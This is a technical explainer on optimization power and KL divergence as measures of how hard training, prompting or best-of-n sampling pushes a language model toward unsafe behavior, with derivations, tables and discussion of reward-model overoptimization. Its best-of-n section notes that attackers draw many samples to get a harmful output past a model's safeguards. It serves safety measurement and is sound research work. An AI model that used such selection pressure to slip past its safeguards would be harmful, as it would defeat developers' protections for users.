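# Optimization power and KL divergence as measures of how hard a policy was pushed toward unsafe behavior

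## Two ways to count selection in bits

Optimization power and Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) both measure, in bits, how strongly a process has selected among possible outcomes. AI safety researchers use such measures to describe how hard training, sampling or prompting has pushed a model toward some behavior, including behavior its developers regard as unsafe. Optimization power depends on a ranking of the outcomes and measures how improbable a result at least as good as the one obtained would have been without the selection. KL divergence needs no ranking and measures how far the whole distribution of outcomes has moved, and the two can give very different values for the same model.

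Both methods start with a set of possible outcomes. An outcome is whatever the process produces, such as a chess position, the state of a room, or a language model's answer to a prompt. The base distribution, p, gives the probability of each outcome before selection, and the shifted distribution, q, gives the probabilities afterwards. For language models, p and q are usually two versions of one model, for example from before and after a round of training. Machine-learning researchers call a model in this role a policy, so the two versions can also be called the base policy and the shifted policy. An ordering ranks the outcomes from worst to best by a stated criterion. "Best" means only highest by that criterion, so someone measuring pressure toward harm ranks the most harmful outcome highest.

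Each bit corresponds to a halving of probability. An event with probability 1/2 counts as one bit, 1/4 as two, and 1/1,024 as ten. In general, an event with probability P counts as −log₂ P bits. Much of the machine-learning literature uses natural logarithms instead, which give nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed the measure in two online essays. The first, *Optimization* (2008), has the recipe: collect every state that ranks at least as high as the one the process achieved, add up their share of the space of possibilities, and take the logarithm of the reciprocal. A process with 20 bits of power can hit a target that is one in a million. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he tied that share to a prior measure describing how likely things would be in the absence of optimization. In the notation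 used here, the optimization power of an outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ p(outcomes ranked at least as high as x).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such measures, gives a simple example in which a process achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the result counts as 2 bits. The best outcome would count as 3 bits and the worst as 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

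The base distribution doesn't have to be uniform. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant imagines a robot built to tidy a room. He gives the room a probability of only 1/2048 of ending up tidy without the robot. With the robot, the room ends up tidy, and that outcome counts as −log₂(1/2048) = 11 bits.

For a random process, the same review averages optimization power over the outcomes of q to get mean optimization power. If the robot tidied the room on nine days out of ten and left it untidy on the tenth, its mean would be 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.9 bits. Molecular biologists use the single-outcome formula under the name functional information, which Szostak introduced in 2003. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen, Griffin and colleagues, 2007) applied it to letter sequences, simulated organisms and RNA.

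Under this definition, bits add across independent tasks, so a machine that always brings an eight-state puzzle to its best state scores 3 bits on one puzzle and 6 bits on two. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* found it odd that a puzzle solver would seem to get stronger with use. Fixing the unit, per answer or per deployment, before making comparisons avoids this problem.

The other property is that the score depends only on rank. If a mildly rude answer and instructions for a weapon are adjacent in the ordering, the gap in severity between them doesn't affect the score. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to account for severity by replacing probabilities with shares of expected utility, counted upward from the worst outcome. This fails because adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the score arbitrarily low.

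### KL divergence

KL divergence compares the two distributions outcome by outcome:

KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

KL divergence is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the new distribution q and the old distribution p are identical.

For the robot that succeeds nine times in ten, the probability of a tidy room rises from 1/2048 to 0.9, a factor of about 1,843, or 10.85 bits. The probability of an untidy room falls from almost 1 to 0.1, a change of −3.32 bits. The weighted average is 0.9 × 10.85 − 0.1 × 3.32, or about 9.43 bits, a little under the robot's mean optimization power.

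The order of the two distributions matters. KL(p||q) averages over what happens without the robot, when the room is nearly always untidy, and comes to only 3.31 bits. Roughly, KL(q||p) is large when the process makes rare outcomes common, while KL(p||q) is large when it makes common outcomes rare. For a robot that never fails, KL(q||p) is exactly 11 bits but KL(p||q) is infinite, because an untidy room has some probability under p and none under q. KL(q||p) is therefore the direction to use for measuring how far a policy has moved toward behavior that was once rare. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same direction for language models, with the optimized policy first and the initial policy second.

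Language model researchers first used KL divergence to limit how far training moved a policy, and later to measure how hard the policy had been optimized. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error so that its outputs score higher. The scores came from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. To keep the policy close to the original model, they subtracted a penalty proportional to KL(q||p) from the score. They either fixed the penalty's weight or adjusted it to hold the divergence near a chosen value.

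Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* because it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. They varied the penalty's weight to produce a range of policies, then asked people to compare each policy's summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. The team identified one of its most extreme policies by its KL of 250.

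Hilton and Gao (2022), in a post for OpenAI on Goodhart's law, wrote that KL divergence "measures how much optimization we have done". A bound on reward supports this description mathematically. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies a model in which the true rewards of the possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the base policy picks an answer independently of those rewards. If a policy diverges from the base by at most K nats, its expected true reward can rise by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The best choice of t gives a ceiling of σ√(2K), so the improvement is at most two standard deviations for two nats and four for eight nats.

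That is only an upper limit, and in the same model the amount of human preference data sets a second one, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once K is large enough that the second limit is the lower of the two, a policy can keep moving away from its base without any further gain in what people wanted.

### Where the two measures give the same number

Hilton and Gao supported their reading of KL divergence with a special case. In it, we draw outcomes from p until one falls inside a chosen subset, and keep that one. If the subset has probability f under p, every outcome inside it becomes 1/f times as likely as before, and everything outside it becomes impossible. The ratio q/p is therefore 1/f for every outcome q can produce, so the KL divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) under q, is log(1/f).

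Suppose the subset is the top fraction f of an ordering. A sample from p matches or beats an outcome at the threshold with probability f, so that outcome's optimization power is also log(1/f). For the top quarter, both measures equal 2 bits.

The agreement depends on the subset being at the top of the ordering. The formula for KL divergence holds for a subset anywhere in the ordering, as a few cases with eight equally likely outcomes show.

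| Outcomes after selection | KL(q\|\|p), bits | Mean optimization power, bits |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, as before | 0 | 1.09 |
| The best two, equally likely | 2 | 2.5 |
| The worst two, equally likely | 2 | 0.10 |
| Always the best | 3 | 3 |

Restricting the process to the two worst outcomes gives the same KL divergence as restricting it to the two best. If the ordering runs from harmless to harmful, KL divergence alone therefore cannot show whether a training run made a model safer or more dangerous. Mean optimization power can, but it is above zero even in the first row, where nothing has happened, because a random draw usually lands somewhere above the bottom of the ranking. With a very finely graded ordering, random draws average one nat, so a small mean is not a sign of selection unless one first subtracts the base distribution's mean.

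### The choice of base distribution

All of these figures depend on the default distribution p, which is often a matter of judgment. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the default distribution "is the entire problem". For example, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A measure of optimization should reflect this difference but can do so only through p, so choosing p determines how hard each outcome is taken to be.

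Another participant in that discussion worried that the measure depends on what the observer knows. A person who has read the robot's program knows that the room will be tidy, so the result is not improbable to them, and the optimization appears to vanish as understanding grows.

The Bayesian reply is that p describes what one would expect if no optimizer were at work. Learning how the robot works does not change that expectation, but learning more about the room might. Someone who becomes more confident that the room would stay untidy by itself should credit the robot with more bits. For readers who dislike defining a physical quantity through beliefs, the robot example also comes with an experiment, in which one sets up the same messy room twice, puts the robot in only one of them, and compares the results.

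This answers the worry about knowledge. It is a weaker answer to the first objection, since two careful people can still disagree about what would have happened otherwise. But dropping p would be worse. A third commenter imagines a list of outcomes that includes countless ways of breaking the laws of physics, all ranked below the ordinary course of events. Counting the outcomes without weighting them by p would make anything look like a superb optimizer.

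Yudkowsky held that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected on Bayesian grounds that the strength of evidence depends on the ratio of the actual event's probability with an optimizer to its probability without one, not on the total probability of all outcomes at least as good. If every known optimizer achieves at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result counts against the presence of an optimizer, even though chance alone would produce one that good only once in 1,024 tries. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over what the optimizer produces, is KL(q||p). KL divergence is therefore better suited to measuring evidence that something has changed, and optimization power to describing how high a result ranks.

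Language models make part of this easier because p can be an actual model whose probabilities a researcher can compute, but the researcher still has to choose which model. Stiennon and colleagues measured divergence from a model that had already learned to write summaries, and they would have found different values had they started from the general model it was built on. The choice can matter more for safety. Suppose a dangerous answer has a probability of one in 1,000 after a model's initial training and one in a million after safety training, and an attacker then makes the model give that answer every time. The shift is about 20 bits measured from the safety-trained model and about 10 measured from the earlier one. The larger figure includes undoing the safety training, while the smaller one covers only what the attack added to the original model's tendencies.

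### Power and effort

Neither measure accounts for how much work the search took. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* illustrated this with two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so only two outputs succeed and success counts as 9,999,999 bits of selection. In the second, the output must play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Far more outputs satisfy that, so success counts as fewer bits, even though the second task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

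Yudkowsky accepted the observation but denied that it was an objection. He replied that the first task looks easy because a person sees the short program at once, but a searcher trying strings at random would find it the harder of the two. To him, power describes how small the target is, not how much effort a given mind needs to hit it. In *Optimization* he had already proposed dividing power by the resources used, and called the result intelligence. A commenter there explained that some such division is necessary because, with unlimited resources, the best method is usually to try everything. The point was still disputed in a later thread, *How to measure optimisation power*, where one participant maintained that the measure already accounts for computing time and memory implicitly.

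An AI can expend enormous effort and still score low on optimization power. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around the sun to keep checking that the coin is gone. Its optimization power is about one bit, since the coin already had an even chance of not landing heads. KL divergence is also one bit when computed over the coin alone. It is larger only if the description of an outcome includes the machinery.

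The terms are also used inconsistently. One commenter uses "pressure" to mean effort, and another uses it for the optimization power of a single run. Aouad and colleagues call the same cap on KL divergence "optimization effort" in one passage and "optimization pressure" in another, although it limits only how far the policy moves, not the effort used to move it. Saying that someone pushed a policy hard toward unsafe behavior may therefore mean either that the behavior was very improbable beforehand or that an attacker put a lot of effort into obtaining it. A single well-chosen prompt might produce a one-in-a-million answer with almost no effort, while a large training run might leave the model unchanged.

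Effort needs its own units. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which human researchers become more cost-effective than AI agents at improving some result. Its example is a contest to train a small language model quickly, in which each further 1% of improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Dollars do not convert into bits at a fixed rate. Hilton and Gao report that in their settings reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Reaching the same divergence by sampling many answers and keeping the top-scoring one would have required about 60,000 answers per prompt.

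## A proposal that joins the measures: the least change that would do as well

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* ended without a measure that reflects how much better one outcome is than another. A sequel, posted in August 2023, stated the search for one as a formal problem and published a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment. His proposal uses both preferences and KL divergence. It scores a process by the smallest KL divergence that would have produced a result at least as good, and counts any divergence beyond that as wasted.

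### Seven requirements and an impossibility result

The sequel works with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, so that the gaps between outcomes count as well as their order. The expected utility of a distribution is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. A score for optimization then depends on the base distribution p, the shifted distribution q and the utility function, and the sequel asks seven things of it:

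1. Continuity: a small change in p, q or the utilities changes the score only slightly.
2. Scale invariance: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
3. Translation invariance: so does adding the same number to every utility.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: if q and p have the same expected utility, the score is zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: a higher expected utility always means a higher score.
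6. Convex-linearity: a mixture of two distributions scores the same mixture of their two scores.
7. The measure should be "interesting and not weird".

The second and third requirements exist because a utility function, like a temperature scale, has no natural unit or zero point. The sixth holds exactly when the score is an average over single outcomes, as mean optimization power is. The last is informal. A measure should provide information that expected utility does not, and a terrible but impossible outcome should not distort it the way it distorted the earlier score based on shares of expected utility.

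The first six requirements leave almost no freedom. Convex-linearity means that the score is an average of numbers attached to the outcomes. Strict monotonicity means that those numbers must rank all distributions exactly as expected utility does, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem they must be the original utilities with a different unit and zero. The fourth requirement places the zero at the base distribution's expected utility. One score that meets all six is the gain in expected utility divided by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. This score is sensible, but it is only expected utility in other units, so it fails the seventh requirement. The sequel calls this moderately strong evidence, not proof, that no measure meets all seven, because some subtler choice of unit might still be interesting.

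Earlier proposals fail for different reasons. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes one by John Wentworth, who converts utilities into a probability distribution in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the average number of bits needed to encode the outcomes. But doubling every utility doubles the number of bits, so the unit is arbitrary. Alex Altair's 2012 suggestion, adapted to two distributions, divides the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the base's expected utility. Adding a constant to every utility changes this ratio.

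Scaling or translating the utility function doesn't change Yudkowsky's measure, since it uses only the ordering of outcomes, and in its averaged form the measure is convex-linear. It fails the other three formal requirements. It isn't continuous, because as a lower-ranked outcome slowly improves toward the one obtained, the score stays constant and then drops suddenly when the two tie. The measure also gives a positive score to a distribution whose expected utility hasn't changed, and it can give a higher score to a distribution with lower expected utility.

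Whether these are faults is debatable. One reader of the sequel imagined someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or get away with an armed robbery that pays less. The reader asked why the robbery should count as less optimization when it is harder to pull off. The reply was that both readings are reasonable, and that the requirements reflect a wish to count only useful optimization. The same choice arises with harmful behavior. A developer may want to know how improbable a model's harmful answers used to be, or how much more harm the model now does on average, and only the second question calls for strict monotonicity.

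### Garrabrant's measure, step by step

Garrabrant gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five formal requirements. His measure starts from a notion of disturbance that ignores goals, for which the sequel uses KL divergence. The next step is to find the expected utility of q and consider every distribution p′ that does at least as well. Among these, one picks the distribution closest to p. The credit is the divergence between the two:

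credit(q) = min KL(p||p′), over all p′ with expected utility at least as high as that of q.

A process that moved the distribution far may therefore get little credit, because a much smaller change might have done as well. The sequel calls the excess "wasted motion".

If q is worse than p, this formula gives zero, because p already does at least as well without any change. To score losses, the sequel subtracts a second term, the least disturbance needed to make q as good as p again. This treats the loss as accidental damage. For a process that lowers utility on purpose, the sequel suggests counting the least disturbance needed to do even worse.

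Without convex-linearity, the measure has no score for a single outcome. Suppose a base distribution gives two outcomes equal chances, and a process raises the chance of the better one to 75%. Garrabrant's credit for this process is 0.21 bits. The new distribution is also an equal mixture of the base, which has zero credit, and a process that always succeeds, which has infinite credit. No average of per-outcome scores could give all three values.

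The infinity arises, as it did for the robot that never fails, because Garrabrant puts the base first, whereas language-model training usually puts it second. With the base first, the divergence also barely depends on how rare a behavior used to be. Suppose a model's unsafe rate, the probability that its output falls in a stated unsafe set, rises to 50%. Comparing only the safe and unsafe classes, Garrabrant's KL(p||q) is about 1 bit whether the old rate was one in 1,000 or one in a million. The usual KL(q||p) is 3.98 bits for one in 1,000 and 8.97 bits for one in a million.

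The order of the two distributions matters for ordinary selection too. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives both divergences for best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. With finely graded scores and n = 100, its formulas give 3.6 nats when the best-of-n distribution comes first and 94.4 nats when the base policy does. For measuring pressure toward harm, it makes sense to keep Garrabrant's idea but put the shifted distribution first.

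The closest distribution then multiplies each output's base probability by e^(βr), where r is the output's reward and β sets the strength of the push, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Mroueh gives this solution for the problem that reinforcement learning for language models tries to solve, maximizing expected reward under a cap on KL(q||p). Garrabrant's problem instead fixes the expected reward and minimizes the divergence, but the same family of "tilted" distributions solves it.

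### An example with three outcomes

The sequel uses three equally likely outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, to show that Yudkowsky's measure violates strict monotonicity. One policy always produces the middle outcome, and the other produces the worst or the best outcome with equal probability.

Two of the three outcomes are at least as good as the middle one, so the first policy's mean optimization power is log₂(3/2), or 0.585 bits. For the second policy, the worst outcome counts as 0 bits and the best as log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, so the mean is 0.792 bits. KL divergence ranks the two policies in the opposite order. The first policy raises the middle outcome's probability from 1/3 to 1, a divergence of 1.585 bits. The second raises the probabilities of the worst and best outcomes from 1/3 to 1/2 each, a divergence of 0.585 bits.

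| Policy | Expected utility | Mean optimization power, bits | KL(q\|\|p), bits | Least KL for a result at least as good, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.33 | 0.723 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the middle outcome | 3 | 0.585 | 1.585 | 0.123 |
| Half worst, half best | 2 | 0.792 | 0.585 | 0 |

Mean optimization power gives a higher score to the policy that made matters worse on average. Subtracting the base's mean of 0.723 bits doesn't change this ranking, because the better policy then has a negative score and the worse one a positive score. KL divergence gives the better policy a higher score here, but only by chance, since it doesn't take the ordering into account.

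The sequel does not apply Garrabrant's measure to this example, but the calculation is short. In his original order, the closest distribution to p with an expected utility of 3 gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the credit is 0.138 bits. The half-and-half policy scores −0.020 bits. With the usual order, the closest distribution is about 16%, 36% and 48%, with a divergence of 0.123 bits. The policy that always produces the middle outcome moved 1.585 bits, so 1.462 of them were wasted by this standard. Those bits made the middle outcome certain, which earns no credit when utility is averaged over outcomes. If the outcomes were degrees of harm, someone might well care whether a model is reliably dangerous or only sometimes so, and would then not consider those bits wasted.

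A participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested a different repair that needs no utilities. It takes the mean optimization power of q measured against p and subtracts the mean optimization power of q measured against itself. In the example, this gives 0.585 bits to the policy that always produces the middle outcome and 0.292 to the half-and-half policy, the same order as expected utility. If the best outcome were worth 10 instead of 4, however, the half-and-half policy would have the higher expected utility, but the scores would not change.

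### Related measures

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, started from prediction and arrived at a measure close to Garrabrant's. They ask how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does so scores 0.69 nats, or one bit.

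In a single decision, this score equals the least KL(q||p) that would reach the same expected utility, with p as the uniformly random policy. The paper does not put it this way, but it follows because the best predictor is a tilted distribution. The log of its ratio to the uniform distribution is a linear function of utility, so the average of that log depends only on the expected utility achieved. In the three-outcome example, the policy that always produces the middle outcome gets the same 0.123 bits. The half-and-half policy gets 0.027 bits because MacDermott and colleagues count deliberate failure as goal-directed too, although they note that one could attach a minus sign to it. The uniform policy is a poor base for a language model because it produces random strings of text, so measuring what training did requires the actual base model instead.

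Another version of this measure uses only ranks. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) look for the policy with the highest win rate at each level of KL(q||p). The win rate is the probability that an answer from the new policy ranks at least as high as an answer from the base policy to the same prompt. They chose it because people's comparisons between answers reveal an ordering but not a scale. The solution is again a tilted distribution, with an answer's percentile under the base policy in place of its reward. By their formulas, an unchanged policy has a 50% win rate, and a 75% win rate requires a divergence of at least 0.59 bits. A policy that wins 75% of comparisons at a divergence of 20 bits has therefore diverged over 19 bits more than that win rate requires.

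### Splitting KL divergence by rank

An exact identity shows where such excess divergence can come from. None of the sources on optimization power states it, but it is the standard chain rule for KL divergence applied to ranks. Let r be the rank of outcome x, with tied outcomes sharing a rank. The probability of x is the probability of its rank times the probability of x among outcomes of that rank, so

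q(x)/p(x) = [q(r)/p(r)] × [q(x|r)/p(x|r)].

Taking logs turns the product into a sum, and averaging under q gives

KL(q||p) = KL between the two distributions of rank + average KL among equally ranked outcomes.

Mean optimization power depends only on how p and q distribute probability over ranks, so the second term doesn't affect it. Suppose a model gives one in every 1,024 replies in French, and training makes it always reply in French without changing how harmful its replies are. KL divergence rises by 10 bits. If the ordering ranks replies only by harm, and language was unrelated to harm before training, all 10 bits are drift among equals and mean optimization power doesn't change.

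The other source of disagreement is that the first term can be large without any upward movement. A policy may move down the ordering, or it may concentrate on middle outcomes, as in the three-outcome example. The outcomes there all have different ranks, so drift among equals is zero and the first term accounts for all 1.585 bits.

Mroueh assumes that best-of-n sampling preserves the relative frequencies of responses with the same reward. There is then no drift among these responses, and the KL divergence between the policies equals the divergence between their reward distributions. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, and experiments have found that it diverges more than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain. Gui and colleagues warn that policies with the same KL divergence can behave in radically different ways. In their tests, large differences in response length did not show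 up in estimated KL, partly because they had to estimate the divergence of a very high-dimensional distribution from a limited sample.

### Two ranks, safe and unsafe

The simplest ordering for a safety question has only two ranks, with unsafe outcomes above safe ones. Let a be the unsafe rate of the base policy and b that of the shifted policy. The rank term becomes

d(b||a) = b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

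This is the binary KL, the divergence between two coins that land on "unsafe" with probabilities b and a. Because drift among equals is never negative, the total KL(q||p) is at least the binary KL. The two are equal when the shift changes only how often the policy is unsafe and leaves the relative frequencies within each class unchanged.

Garrabrant's idea also yields the binary KL for this ordering. If an unsafe outcome has utility 1 and a safe one 0, expected utility is the unsafe rate, and the least divergence that raises the rate from a to b is d(b||a). Any divergence above that was not needed to raise the unsafe rate that far, although it may have served another purpose, such as making the model more helpful.

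Mean optimization power is b log(1/a), because an unsafe outcome counts as log(1/a) and a safe one as zero. The values below are for a starting unsafe rate of one in 1,000.

| Unsafe rate after the shift | Binary KL, bits | Mean optimization power, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 3.98 | 4.98 |
| 100% | 9.97 | 9.97 |

Mean optimization power never exceeds the binary KL by more than one bit. The difference is the entropy of the new policy's split between safe and unsafe behavior, which is at most one bit, minus a term that is tiny when unsafe behavior was rare under the original policy. With only two ranks, then, any large gap between total KL and mean optimization power means that the policy either shifted probability among behaviors of the same rank or became safer.

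A developer can also use the floor in reverse, to calculate the highest unsafe rate that a measured KL allows. If total KL is 2 bits and the base policy was unsafe once in 1,000 outputs, the shifted policy can be unsafe at most about 29% of the time, whatever the training was for. This limit holds only for the prompt distribution on which the developer measured the divergence, and it doesn't show whether the rate rose at all.

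### A ceiling on mean optimization power

With more than two ranks, mean optimization power can exceed KL divergence by more than one bit, but there is still a limit. This limit follows from two results in statistics, though no source states it for optimization power.

Let U be the base probability of an outcome at least as high as the one obtained, so that optimization power in nats is −ln U. When outcomes come from the base policy, U is at most t with probability at most t. For example, the base policy produces a result in its top 5% at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a p-value.

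The first result, from *Testing with p-values* (2020), is that E = κU^(κ−1) is an e-variable for any κ between 0 and 1, meaning that it is non-negative and its average under the base distribution p is at most 1. The second, from a proof in *Rao-Blackwellized e-variables* (2025), is that the average logarithm of an e-variable under another distribution q is at most the KL divergence of q from p. Intuitively, this is because multiplying p by an e-variable gives another distribution (or something with total probability below one), and no such distribution can predict the outcomes of q better than q itself.

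Now let m be the mean optimization power of q and D the divergence KL(q||p), both in nats. The average logarithm of E under q is ln κ + (1 − κ)m, so this is at most D. When m is above 1, the choice κ = 1/m gives the tightest limit:

m − 1 − ln m ≤ D.

For a given D, the largest possible mean optimization power is the value of m at which the two sides are equal. In bits:

| KL(q\|\|p) | Highest possible mean optimization power |
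|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 3.86 |
| 10 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 107.7 |

The first row is the average for random draws under a very finely graded ordering. With such an ordering, a policy can reach the ceiling exactly by multiplying each outcome's base probability by κU^(κ−1), so no tighter general bound exists. The ceiling rises steeply when the divergence is near zero. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, mean optimization power can increase by about 0.14 nats, roughly the square root of twice the divergence.

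High mean optimization power therefore requires high KL divergence. The reverse doesn't hold, because a policy can also move a long way down the ordering. The ceiling is useful for safety because it applies to every ordering. If a policy's KL divergence from its base is one bit, its mean optimization power is at most 3.86 bits under any definition of harm, including one that nobody has written down yet.

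KL divergence also gives a lower limit on mean optimization power under one ordering, which ranks outcomes by the ratio q(x)/p(x), so that those whose probability grew by the largest factor come first. Under the base policy, the chance of drawing an outcome with a ratio of at least t is at most 1/t, since otherwise the probabilities under q would add up to more than one. An outcome's optimization power is therefore at least log(q(x)/p(x)), and averaging under q makes mean optimization power at least KL(q||p). KL divergence is thus close to the policy's optimization power toward whatever it now does more often. But this ordering is derived from the change in the policy, and it may have nothing to do with harm.

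### Many outputs at once

The surplus of optimization power over KL divergence disappears for large batches of outputs. If a batch of n outputs is given a total score, its optimization power is minus the logarithm of the probability that the base policy would produce a batch scoring at least as high. That probability usually shrinks exponentially as n grows, and twice the rate of shrinkage per output is known in statistics as the Bahadur slope of a test. *Efficiency of Exponentiality Tests Based on a Special Property of Exponential Distribution* (2016) gives the classical bound that the slope is at most twice the KL divergence. As n grows, optimization power per output is therefore at most KL(q||p) in the limit, however the batch is scored.

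*Bayes Risk for Goodness of Fit Tests* (2026) shows that scoring by the log of the likelihood ratio reaches this maximum. It also shows how much a cruder score can lose, using the example of a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak, shifted to the right. For a shift of 1, the formulas give 0.368 nats per observation for the likelihood ratio. The sign test, which records only whether each observation is above zero, gives 0.216 nats. This is the binary KL between the chances of landing above zero, which are 50% without the shift and about 82% with it. Labeling outputs only as safe or unsafe loses information in the same way, unless only the policy's unsafe rate changed.

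### A binary KL read as a number of bits

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a binary KL to estimate how much a designer would have to tell an AI to keep it safe. In their model, the designer has true preferences over outcomes, but the AI maximizes a proxy reward, a score built from whatever the designer managed to communicate. They ask how many bits of information about the true preferences the proxy must contain if a very capable AI is to stay above a safety threshold V. Under their assumptions, the answer is at least

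(1/α) × d(V||ε).

Here ε is slightly more than the value expected from an AI that optimizes a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences. The function d takes V and ε as the probabilities that two coins land heads. The quantity α is the highest probability with which a capable AI could bring about any one specified outcome, averaged over environments.

When ε is very small, d(V||ε) is roughly V log(1/ε). Marklund and colleagues show that, in a simple case, log(1/ε) is the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, which is about 20 bits if one outcome in a million is safe. It is also the optimization power of reaching the safe set from a uniform base, with safe outcomes at the top of the ordering. A process that succeeds with probability V therefore has a mean optimization power of V log(1/ε), so their approximation replaces a binary KL with a mean optimization power,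 although they don't describe it that way. If V is one half and ε is one in a million, the approximation gives 9.97 bits and the exact binary KL is 8.97 bits. The one-bit difference is the entropy of a fair coin, as it was for the two-rank ordering.

The proof for their simplest case also goes from a full divergence to a binary one. Each outcome is either safe or unsafe and carries one of 1/α labels at random, and only outcomes with one particular label turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know in advance which label, so the proxy has to single out a safe outcome for every one. Each choice requires at least d(V||ε) bits on average. If α is also one in a million, the total is about nine million bits.

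Safe outcomes are rare in this model, at least among those a capable optimizer might aim for, whereas in a safety-trained language model the unsafe outputs are usually the rare ones. The bits measure how much the designer must communicate to make safety likely, not how hard anyone pushed a policy toward harm.

The result is large mostly because of the factor 1/α, which turns nine bits into nine million. This factor depends on the assumption that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward. They argue that the factor may stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But the extension still assumes that nothing learned about one group applies to another, and a reward model trained on human comparisons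 is useful only to the extent that what it learns about one group does apply to others.

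## Best-of-n sampling: the two measures nearly agree

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. Developers use it to get better answers without retraining the model, and attackers use it to get harmful ones, since one of many attempts may get past the model's safeguards. If the scorer gives more harmful outputs higher scores, a larger n pushes the policy harder toward harm. The base policy, the scorer and n fully determine the shifted policy, so both measures have simple formulas when outputs are ordered by score.

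### Deriving the formulas

As before, let U be the base probability of an output that scores at least as high as the one obtained, so that optimization power in nats is −ln U. Suppose the score is continuous and ties never occur. For a single draw from the base policy, U is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws is the one with the smallest U. All n values exceed u with probability (1 − u)ⁿ, so the smallest has density n(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹. Under the base policy the density is 1 everywhere, which makes this expression the factor by which best-of-n changes an output's probability:

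q/p = n(1 − U)ⁿ⁻¹.

KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the outputs of best-of-n, or ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln(1 − U). That average is −1/n, so

KL(q||p) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Mean optimization power is the average of −ln U. For one random draw, −ln U follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the distribution often used for the lifetime of a light bulb. (Mroueh uses the same change of variable to derive the KL formula.) Keeping the best of n draws is like lighting n bulbs and waiting for the last to fail. With n bulbs burning, the first failure takes 1/n on average, the next takes 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which takes 1. Adding these waits gives

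mean optimization power = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

| n | KL(q\|\|p), nats (bits) | Mean optimization power, nats (bits) | Mean power minus the base's 1 nat, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (0) | 1.00 (1.44) | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 (0.92) | 2.08 (3.01) | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 (8.5) | 7.49 (10.8) | 6.49 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 (14.4) | 11.58 (16.7) | 10.58 |

The last column subtracts 1 nat, the average for a random draw, so that both measures are zero without selection. The remaining gap is 0.45 nats at n = 4 and 0.58 nats at n = 1,000, and it never exceeds 0.58 nats (0.83 bits). Both measures grow like ln n, so when n is large, multiplying it by ten adds about 2.3 nats to each.

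The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base policy is about one nat less than ln n. Hilton and Gao note in their post for OpenAI that one might guess ln n, since best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution. The KL is lower because the cutoff is soft. For example, the best of 1,000 draws misses the base policy's top 0.1% about 37% of the time.

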